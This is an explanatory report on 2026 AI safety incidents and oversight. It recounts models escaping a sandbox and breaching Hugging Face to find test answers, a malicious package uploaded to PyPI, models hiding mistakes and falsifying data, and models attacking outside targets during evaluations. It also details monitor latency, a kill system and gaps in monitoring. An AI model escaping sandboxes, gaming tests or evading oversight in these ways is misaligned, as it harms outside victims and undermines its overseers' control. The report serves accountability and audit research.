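OpenAI was testing its models in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a store for software packages, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Tom's Hardware explains that they were looking for answers to the test.

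Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had stopped an attack by an AI agent, without knowing whose agent it was. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach that day, unaware that it was responsible. On July 19, OpenAI discovered the attack on Artifactory and began canceling the affected credentials. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some of the platform's credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realized only then that its models had caused the breach. It said so publicly on July 21, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

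OpenAI gave itself more credit in its first account. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports OpenAI's statement that each company's security team had detected the activity and that the two had then connected. This fits the timeline but obscures how OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to understand what it had found.

OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that AI agents had used Artifactory to communicate with each other in May and had compromised it in early July, causing an outage. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), no monitoring was running on the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

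When Hugging Face investigated the attack, two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and an older version of Opus, would not analyze its logs because the logs included working attack commands, according to Tom's Hardware. Hugging Face turned instead to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. A lab can run its own models without the usual safeguards, so it can investigate in ways an outside victim may not be able to. Even so, Hugging Face initially told the public more than OpenAI did. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post. OpenAI published its own full report on August 26.

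Anthropic found its intrusions before the victims did, but only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organizations it had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

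In one of the three incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python packages. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. So an outsider had contained part of the incident long before anyone at Anthropic knew about it.

The first review also missed a fourth intrusion, from January. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found transcripts that its search had skipped, and these led it to the intrusion. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic had held the evidence for roughly seven months and found the case only because it was preparing to show its records to an outsider.

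Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it said they were closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. A company that investigates itself may prefer the less embarrassing explanation, although Anthropic corrected its own account.

The failure happened partly because responsibility was divided between companies. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. An in-house team might have avoided that misunderstanding. The escape at OpenAI, however, happened on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

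Outside testers sometimes find such problems. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta has also disclosed an intrusion, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

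Labs may handle failures better when their own staff are the users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Employees were using the model for real work, so they were well placed to notice when it did something they hadn't asked for.

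### A stop within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system for stopping models. OpenAI says the system halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It tracks jobs including training, evaluation and data processing. To stop a job, a monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the computers running the model check whether the job still has permission and refuse if it doesn't.

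The delay arises because those computers temporarily store earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the computers refuse all requests until it works again. A fault therefore stops research and can't leave a dangerous job running.

Detecting a failure will probably take much longer than stopping the model. According to Constantin, the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and it adds about 20% to computing costs. An agent that runs one command every five seconds could run 360 commands before an alert at 30 minutes, and seven more in the 35 seconds after it. Stopping the model also doesn't undo what it has already done, so even an instant halt wouldn't have removed Mythos 5's package from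 PyPI.

Control Room covers internal research, so the 35-second figure doesn't show how fast OpenAI could stop a faulty model in ChatGPT or a third-party app. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI runs its customer services on a more centralized system with separate emergency procedures. Stopping a service that people rely on is also a harder decision. A research job can usually wait, but a hospital whose booking app suddenly loses its model may have to turn patients away. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI kept ChatGPT running while it spent a day replacing the model.

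### Reporting deadlines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

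Both deadlines depend on when the lab learns of the incident, so a lab that rarely checks its logs will have little to report. Anthropic took six days to publish the three incidents it identified on July 24, which would be fast enough for California but not for New York. OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face about a day after learning of it, which would satisfy both. Neither law would have shortened the months during which Anthropic had the transcripts but hadn't searched them.

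The test intrusions may not have counted as critical safety incidents anyway. SB 53's definition covers:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds
- a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) that causes death or injury
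- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face breach might fit the last of these, depending on whether escaping through a software flaw counts as deception. New York's amended law largely follows California's definitions. The flattering GPT-4o update and the model that deletes files would almost certainly fall outside both laws.

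OpenAI has promised to disclose some less serious failures voluntarily. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that it will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, will take longer. The delay makes sense if a victim needs time to repair its systems, but the public then waits longest when a failure has affected another company. The six incidents that OpenAI published with the policy included models hiding mistakes and uploading files to public websites. One upload happened the previous October, about 11 months before publication. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says that all six were observed in the last six months, so OpenAI may have taken months to notice that upload.

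The California and New York laws require a lab to report incidents involving its model, even in another company's app. But an app developer that hasn't trained a frontier model has no duty under either law to tell the lab or the state. It could report voluntarily in California, which accepts reports from the public. New York gives the lab 72 hours from when it learns of an incident, so if the developer tells only the lab, and waits 20 days to do it, the state might not get a report until day 23. If the app were the lab's own, the 72 hours would start as soon as the lab discovered the incident. A lab could close much of this gap by requiring developers who use its API to report serious failures promptly.

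Buying the app might also close the reporting gap. Cursor's staff now work for a company that develops frontier models, so if they discover a serious incident involving Grok, SpaceX's deadline for reporting it may start. If the incident involves a rival lab's model, that lab must report it, even though SpaceX has the information. SpaceX might be quick to publicize a competitor's failure, but the competitor would have reason to doubt SpaceX's account and would need Cursor's logs to check it.

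## What outside auditors can test

If a rival lab doubts SpaceX's account of an incident in Cursor, it can't check that account by retesting its own model. It needs Cursor's logs, and perhaps a record of what SpaceX's managers knew. Outside auditors have the same difficulty with every lab. Their findings depend on how much of the system its owner lets them examine, and an integrated lab owns the whole system.

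### Four things to examine

| What the auditor examines | What it can reveal | Who can give access: lab's own app | Who can give access: third-party app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | What the model knows and how it tends to behave | Lab | Lab |
| Finished product | The effect of instructions, memory, tools and filters | Lab | Developer, plus the lab for its own filters |
| Usage logs | What people asked for and what the model did | Lab | Whichever company kept them |
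| Company decisions | What managers knew and whether they followed their own rules | Lab | Each company, for its own part |

In tests of the bare model, testers send it requests with no app around it. Many results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety document for a model it released on September 3, come from such tests. OpenAI switches off its other safeguards for these tests because it wants the model to behave acceptably even when nothing else would catch a mistake.

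A finished product can put the model in situations that a simple test leaves out. On September 29, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and work through email, Slack and text messages. A dot may do many jobs in a row, with different permissions for each, so a test that gives the bare model one job at a time would miss problems that arise across jobs. OpenAI tested for these by putting other jobs between a dot's first job and its last. It flagged moderate overstepping, such as carrying information from one job into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of runs with five jobs in between and 19.7% of runs with ten.

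Usage logs let an auditor test a model on realistic work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given Codex and had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, produce the next step, with another model simulating the tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's attempts (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). An outsider without the logs would have to invent the tasks. Even if the outsider wrote 500 equally realistic ones, there would be only about a 27% chance of seeing any serious misbehavior from Astra.

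Auditors can also only test logs that the lab still has. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on the controls AI vendors already offer, Google keeps logs from its standard monitoring for 90 days, or 60 days for some models with extra safety terms, and OpenAI keeps its logs for 30 days. If an auditor visits once a year and the lab keeps logs for 30 days, the auditor can see about a twelfth of the year's traffic, and none from customers with zero data retention.

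No test of a model can show how a company decided to release it. By testing GPT-4o, an outsider could have discovered that the April 2025 update made it flatter its users, but not that some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt uneasy before the launch. OpenAI's leaders approved Astra's release based on an internal report on its safeguards. The public version omits details that might help attackers, so someone auditing that decision would need the full report.

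A lab controls auditors' access to all four levels of its own app. If the lab refuses to cooperate with an audit of a third-party app, the app's developer can still give the auditor the app's instructions and the developer's own logs.

### Why an API test may not describe the app

Most outside researchers test models through the API, because a script can easily send thousands of requests. But most people use the apps, where the lab may add hidden instructions, choose between versions of the model and filter the answers.

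Safeguards can differ too. OpenAI monitors Astra for actions that its user didn't ask for, and in ChatGPT and Codex the monitor can pause the conversation. OpenAI doesn't apply this monitor to Astra in Chat Completions, one of its two main APIs, because Astra can't reason while using tools there. In the other, the Responses API, the monitor can stop a conversation if the developer uses the features that connect one request to the next. Otherwise, the monitor can only raise alerts. A researcher who tested Astra through Chat Completions would therefore learn nothing about this monitor, even though it runs in ChatGPT.

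In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured how much such differences matter. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the apps and the APIs. They used nine sets of questions, covering general ability, factual reliability, social bias and sycophancy, and asked each question five times. They opened a fresh browser for each question and turned off memory and, where they could, tools. They submitted each question to the app and the API within seconds of each other, so an update in between was unlikely to distort the comparison.

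All seven systems were more accurate through the API than in the apps, by 3.4 percentage points on average. Repeated runs also agreed slightly more often, 96.9% of the time through the API compared with 94.8% in the apps. Some gaps were much larger. One test describes a personal dispute from each side in turn and measures how often the model agrees with whoever is asking. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better on this test through the API, so the app was much more sycophantic than an API test would suggest.

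Testing through the API rather than in ChatGPT can change which model scores higher. On questions about social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% to 93.9%).

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the apps. Adding publicly circulating copies of the apps' hidden instructions barely changed the average absolute gap, from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the settings that control randomness and reasoning didn't reliably close it either. They couldn't verify that the app and the API ran exactly the same version of a model, so different versions may explain part of the gap. That hardly matters to someone who wants to know what the app's users get. A more important limitation is that the researchers turned off memory and tools, which ordinary users leave on, so those users may see even larger differences.

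A correction factor won't solve the problem, because the difference doesn't always go in the same direction. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT responds to people with delusions or conspiracy theories. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played the person. Research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded the replies, and a script ran the same scenarios through the API. The study covers 56 conversations of 20 turns each, split equally between two models and between ChatGPT and the API.

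GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, through the API as in ChatGPT, where it referred the person to outside help 40 times as often. The difference for GPT-5 was smaller and in the opposite direction, with somewhat more harmful behavior in ChatGPT. OpenAI's documentation describes these API versions as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were 14 conversations per combination and only moderate agreement between graders, but the GPT-4o gap is too large for those limitations to explain.

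The results also changed over time. In an August 2025 test through the API, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. When Kirgis and colleagues ran the same scenarios under the same API name in October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

Two smaller comparisons are just as mixed. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.3 through the API and 35.9 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 and 35.7. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave seven models psychological questionnaires and found less hostility through the API than in the consumer apps. Auditors therefore can't tell from API results alone whether an app is safe.

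### The matched-pair audit

Besanson proposes a more systematic version of these comparisons to detect worse service to rival apps. For each pair of identical requests, the auditor records response times, errors and how much text the model can actually handle. The auditor groups the results by region, price tier and volume of use, and allows for volume discounts, published usage limits and measures against abuse. Repeating the tests over several months helps to separate a lasting difference from the effects of a busy week.

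The auditor must also decide in advance which differences between the two channels to remove. Besanson would give both the same instructions and reference documents but keep any tool that only the lab's app can use, since withholding that tool from rivals may be the unfair treatment being tested for. A safety auditor should run the comparison a second time with nothing removed, because the app's instructions and filters may protect its users.

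The number of tests needed depends heavily on what the auditor is looking for. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly through the API and 86.6% in the app, a gap of 3.4 percentage points, which is the average Wang and colleagues found. By a standard calculation, an auditor needs about 1,400 questions per channel for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same questions in both channels reduces the number needed. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the companies, and at that pace 1,400 questions take 28 hours.

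Differences in rare failures take much longer to detect. If serious misbehavior occurs in 0.063% of tasks in one channel and 0.135% in the other, as it did for Astra and Sol in OpenAI's simulation, the auditor needs about 30,000 tasks per channel. At the same pace, testing a single model would take 25 days of continuous work, and the lab might update the model during that time.

A few pairs of requests are enough when the difference between the answers is large. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) describes an audit of seven relays, companies that resell access to many labs' models. The audit paired requests for a lot of reasoning with requests for little or none and compared the answers, which should differ noticeably if the relay is honest. On one relay, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite passed after six pairs, with scores of 0.94 for high-reasoning requests and 0.06 for low-reasoning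 requests. On another, the low-reasoning requests scored 0.93, which suggests that the relay was ignoring the setting and using more reasoning than the customer had asked for. One relay with this fault charged about five times as much for a low-reasoning request as a relay that followed the setting. Six of the seven relays failed on at least one model.

These audits show that two channels differ, and for how long, but not why. Wang and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell a new version of the model from a change in its instructions. The lab or an auditor with internal access could look this up. The auditor could also judge better than an outsider whether the lab meant to disadvantage anyone.

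A lab that knows which accounts belong to the auditor can treat them unusually well. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by using new anonymous accounts, but an auditor working anonymously can't ask for internal documents. A thorough audit therefore needs official access to the system, plus anonymous accounts to check that the public gets the same system. Data that a company selects for researchers has similar weaknesses, as social media auditors have found with the access that EU platform law requires.

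### What evaluators received in 2026

Outside evaluators get anywhere from no time to more than 20 working days with a model before its release. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. On two of those days, it had fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read.

In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra mentioned that someone might be testing it in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short time available, the low rate of misbehavior was not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. Apollo had never been able to read Sol's reasoning, so it could compare Astra's awareness only with that of an older model, GPT-5.5.

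The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra in settings where other AI models simulated every tool. In one test, Astra worked on a difficult hacking exercise in which somebody appeared to have left the internet connected by accident. It attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation, so AISI couldn't tell how far this suspicion explained the attacks.

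AISI also studied whether Astra could evade monitoring, but none of its four tests had Astra working as an agent with tools, where evasion would matter most. AISI couldn't complete tests of that kind and reported that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It had also planned to monitor its hacking tests using summaries of the model's reasoning, which outside users normally get instead of the full text. In long simulated hacking runs, up to 80% of those summaries were missing from the user API.

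OpenAI gave some testers a closer look at its safeguards. Four private firms searched for jailbreaks through a special API that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. They found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, received a version of the model trained not to refuse, as well as two configurations with safeguards. The safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol.

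OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing AISI's unflattering results and Apollo's doubts. But these testers examined the model and its safeguards before dots launched, and they did not examine OpenAI's usage logs. OpenAI reports no new tests by AISI or Apollo for dots, although outside testers helped look for ways to hijack them. In OpenAI's own comparison, dots and Codex behaved much alike. Severe misbehavior occurred in 0.84% of tests with dots, slightly less than with Codex, and the safeguards blocked 87.5% of high-risk hacking requests in dots and 85% in the ordinary setup. This comparison avoids the biggest weakness of the outside studies because OpenAI knows that both products run the same model, though outsiders have to take its word for that.

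Independent researchers complained about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with filters that sent some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to The Next Web (2026), the filters covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, copying the model's abilities and developing frontier models. For requests about developing frontier models, Anthropic planned to make Claude's answers less useful without telling the user. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* traces the complaints to page 13 of the model's system card, which stated that the reduction in quality "will not be visible to the user".

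Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work in this way. The affected share of traffic would probably be much higher for people who study how to build language models, including many safety researchers. If Claude secretly gave weaker answers to 200 of a researcher's 1,000 test questions, the researcher would blame the model for errors that the filter had caused.

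Anthropic apologized within two days and promised to make the limits visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Visible limits still leave the test incomplete, but the researcher can at least count the affected questions and report them separately.

### Legal protection for uninvited testers

Researchers who test an app without the lab's permission may be breaking its terms of service. Wang and colleagues collected their data with software that operates the app automatically, and they warn that the terms may forbid this. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that labs promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for safety research done in good faith.

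The promise about accounts may matter more day to day. To OpenAI, an auditor checking whether ChatGPT will help write malware looks much like a user who wants malware. As a lab gets better at monitoring its own app, it will probably shut out unapproved auditors sooner. A lab could solve this by registering researchers in advance, but it would then know which requests were tests.

Both promises would be voluntary. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against bypassing digital locks. A researcher who wants to test a lab's app today therefore depends largely on the lab's goodwill.

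### App developers as informal auditors

Third-party developers have their own reason to test models, since a developer who misses a fault may lose customers. Before switching to a new version, a careful developer runs it on the app's usual tasks, often alongside models from other labs. Complaints about a model getting worse tend to start this way. A lab's own app draws complaints too. According to Fortune, Anthropic faced a wave of them earlier in 2026 after it quietly changed Claude Code in ways that developers said had degraded it. But most users see only the finished product, while an app's developer can try a different model in the same app to find out whether the model is at fault.

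Developers are unlikely to replace formal auditors. They look for faults that annoy their customers, so they may overlook flattery that customers like. A coding app's developer has little reason to check whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Developers may also keep their results private, because good tests give them an advantage over competitors.

Developers also test models through the API, so they might never notice if Claude Haiku 4.5 flattered people much more in Anthropic's app. Their tests therefore become less representative of what the public experiences as people move from third-party apps to the labs' own.

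Losing developers would make faults harder to find. Suppose that 40 developers use a model and that each has a 5% chance of noticing a particular fault and reporting it publicly. If they work independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%, compared with 40% for ten developers. Formal evaluators who have three days with a model before its release can't make up for that, because many faults appear only over months of ordinary work.

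### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with full access may still have a reason to report good news. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to choose and pay outside auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants and put 233 of them under a new system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

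Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply due to honest auditors joining the new system. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

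The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements or the pay. Labs could easily copy parts of the experiment, for instance by having a second team repeat a random sample of an auditor's tests. Randomly assigning auditors would be harder, because few organizations can audit a frontier model and labs would worry about their secrets. Gujarat also had a fixed legal limit for each pollutant, whereas two honest auditors can disagree about whether a model is safe. That makes it easier for an auditor who wants to keep a client to be lenient.

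The United States is about to try both mandatory and voluntary AI audits. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Those audits start in 2028. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

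The Illinois law and the Accord both focus on the company that develops the model more than on its apps. The Illinois law resembles California's, which makes developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so an auditor will probably check whether the developer follows its framework. The Accord covers company controls. An auditor under either might look at ChatGPT where OpenAI's safety procedures depend on it, but would have no obvious reason to measure how much ChatGPT flatters people or how it differs from the API. Neither covers an independent developer that has never trained a frontier model. Cursor was in roughly that position until SpaceX bought it. SpaceX now has to hire an auditor, who may or may not look beyond Grok.

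Under the Accord, the companies hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system. They must do so a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, on January 31, 2027, so a company could choose its auditor before anyone has settled what the auditor should check. Illinois has until 2028 to improve on this arrangement. Its law calls for independent audits, but if developers can choose, pay and replace their auditors, Gujarat's experience suggests that someone else should repeat a sample of the tests.

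## When safety is the reason for restricting access

Labs decide which outside testers get early access to a new model, and in 2026 they began choosing some of their customers the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI reserved their models' strongest hacking abilities for approved organizations. Restricting access this way keeps dangerous abilities away from criminals, but it can also deny competitors a useful tool.

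Suppose a lab's new model finds 90% of the security flaws in a hospital's software, while its older model finds 60%. The lab sells a scanning service to hospitals, and so does an independent company that pays to use the older model. If the lab reserves the new model for its own service, it keeps the model from thieves who could use it to break into hospitals' systems, but also from the independent company. Hospitals then switch to the lab's service because it finds more flaws. The lab may have restricted access only to stop thieves, but the independent company loses the same customers it would have lost if the lab had been trying to take them.

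The lab could instead check the independent company's security and let it use the new model. Thieves would still have no access, and hospitals could choose between two good scanners. The effect on competition therefore depends mostly on whom the lab lets in.

### Who got Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most advanced model, and said it would not release the model to the public. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. Under a program called Project Glasswing, selected organizations could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic named eleven launch partners besides itself: three companies with large cloud businesses (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four hardware makers (Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom), the bank JPMorganChase, the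 Linux Foundation, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

Several of these companies compete with Anthropic. Google has its own frontier models, Microsoft owns the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. OpenAI and Cursor were not among the named launch partners.

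In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says an attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. 9to5Mac (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Samsung and NATO were among them.

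| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | About 50 Glasswing partners |
| June 2 | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, once they met the security requirements |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 | Organizations that already had Mythos Preview |
| June 9 | Fable 5 (same model with filters) | Everyone |
| June 12 | Both | Nobody |
| June 26 | Mythos 5 | A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers |
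| July 1 | Fable 5 | Everyone |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security and life sciences organizations |

Anthropic did not make all of these decisions alone. It withdrew both models in June because a US directive barred foreign nationals from using them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). The government then approved a limited return for Mythos 5. On the same day, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI accepted this process as a temporary step but said it should not become "the long-term default". When a government picks the customers, exclusions are less likely to be a lab's attempt to hurt its rivals, although the lab may still influence the list.

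Restricting access to Mythos became more commercially valuable to Anthropic in August. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and suggests fixes. In early June, it used Anthropic's public models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, so a rival scanner could use the same ones. Info-Tech's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic put Mythos 5 into its code-scanning service for businesses. By November, Claude Security ran on Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A rival now needs Anthropic's approval to use the same model.

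There is a reasonable safety argument for using Mythos this way. A scanner can give customers only a list of flaws and fixes, whereas someone with direct access to the model can ask it to write an attack. Integration therefore lets Anthropic help more defenders benefit from a dangerous model without giving them direct access. An independent company's scanner could impose the same limits, but Anthropic would have to trust the company to keep them.

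### What Fable's filters hold back

Anthropic went from giving a few dozen approved organizations access to releasing a public version in nine weeks. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company had earlier considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. According to Anthropic's launch post, Fable 5's filters send requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 if they concern cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a new model on another model's answers).

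The case for the cybersecurity filters is strong. Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could defeat them, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that works on almost any forbidden request. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The filters also block a lot of legitimate work. They affect fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes sessions that have nothing to do with security. A company building a security tool on Fable might trigger them in most of its sessions.

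The biology and chemistry filters are broader. Anthropic chose to send most requests in these fields to Opus 4.8 because it wanted to release Fable quickly and was no longer sure that blocking only obvious weapons questions was enough. But the same post says Anthropic's own protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Nine of their 14 targets yielded strong candidates, which Anthropic was investigating further. An outside drug company working on the same targets would have had to use the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised some researchers access within weeks, and by November life scientists could apply through a verification program.

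Safety and commercial interests overlap most in Fable's limits on AI development. After apologizing for secretly weakening Fable's answers to some AI developers, Anthropic said it would pass their requests to Opus 4.8 and tell them. *Why Anthropic Freaked Out the AI Industry This Week* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the limits stop "foreign adversaries" from using its best model to catch up with the United States. The limits also stop competitors, including American ones, from using the model to catch up. Help with training a language model is no use to a thief who wants to break into a hospital, so the harm these limits prevent is much less direct.

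Some customers already distrusted Anthropic's motives. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, drawing on The Information's reporting, says that Anthropic had invited the design companies Figma and Canva to be partners in Claude Design, its design tool. Shortly before launch, Anthropic added so many features that the tool competed with their products, and Figma withdrew from the partnership. Developers then worried that Anthropic might restrict even basic features of AI apps to protect its own. The investor Martin Casado had predicted in April that soon only the labs would have the most powerful models. He is on Cursor's board, so he has an interest in the argument, but he also knows what it is like to depend on a competitor's model.

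### Astra in stages

In spring 2026, OpenAI also restricted a security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to approved users, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026). A month earlier, Altman had dismissed the restrictions on access to Mythos as "fear-based marketing", according to *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders* (2026) in The Machine Herald, an AI-written news site.

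OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, it said it would slow the model's development until it had suitable safeguards, because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did have these abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack. If someone opened a file in that browser, the attack could run commands on their computer.

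OpenAI therefore separated Astra's strongest hacking abilities from the rest of the model. A small group of testers would get those abilities first, followed by more defenders through its Daybreak Blue program. Everyone else would get Astra with safeguards. When OpenAI released the model on September 3, a limited group of organizations could use it immediately, while paying ChatGPT customers and API developers had to wait until "the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The announced timetable gave ChatGPT no head start over third-party apps.

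The delay also hurt OpenAI. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused some of its training for two weeks, and it did not restart one large training run until August 28. A lab that only wanted to handicap other companies' apps would have no reason to delay its own next model.

One safeguard does treat OpenAI's own apps differently from apps built on its API. When OpenAI's monitor for unauthorized actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Where the monitor can intervene in the API, the task stops. Suppose the monitor wrongly interrupts 10 of every 1,000 long coding tasks. Codex users approve the flagged actions and all 1,000 tasks finish, but a rival app built on the API finishes only 990, and its users blame the app. OpenAI could send the flagged action to the rival app and let its user decide, but it would have to trust the app to ask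 the user instead of approving everything automatically.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of security requests from users it considers high-risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). An independent security company could look high-risk for the same reasons a criminal would. Unless the company gets special access, its product may be worse than an approved competitor's.

### Will labs stop selling their best models?

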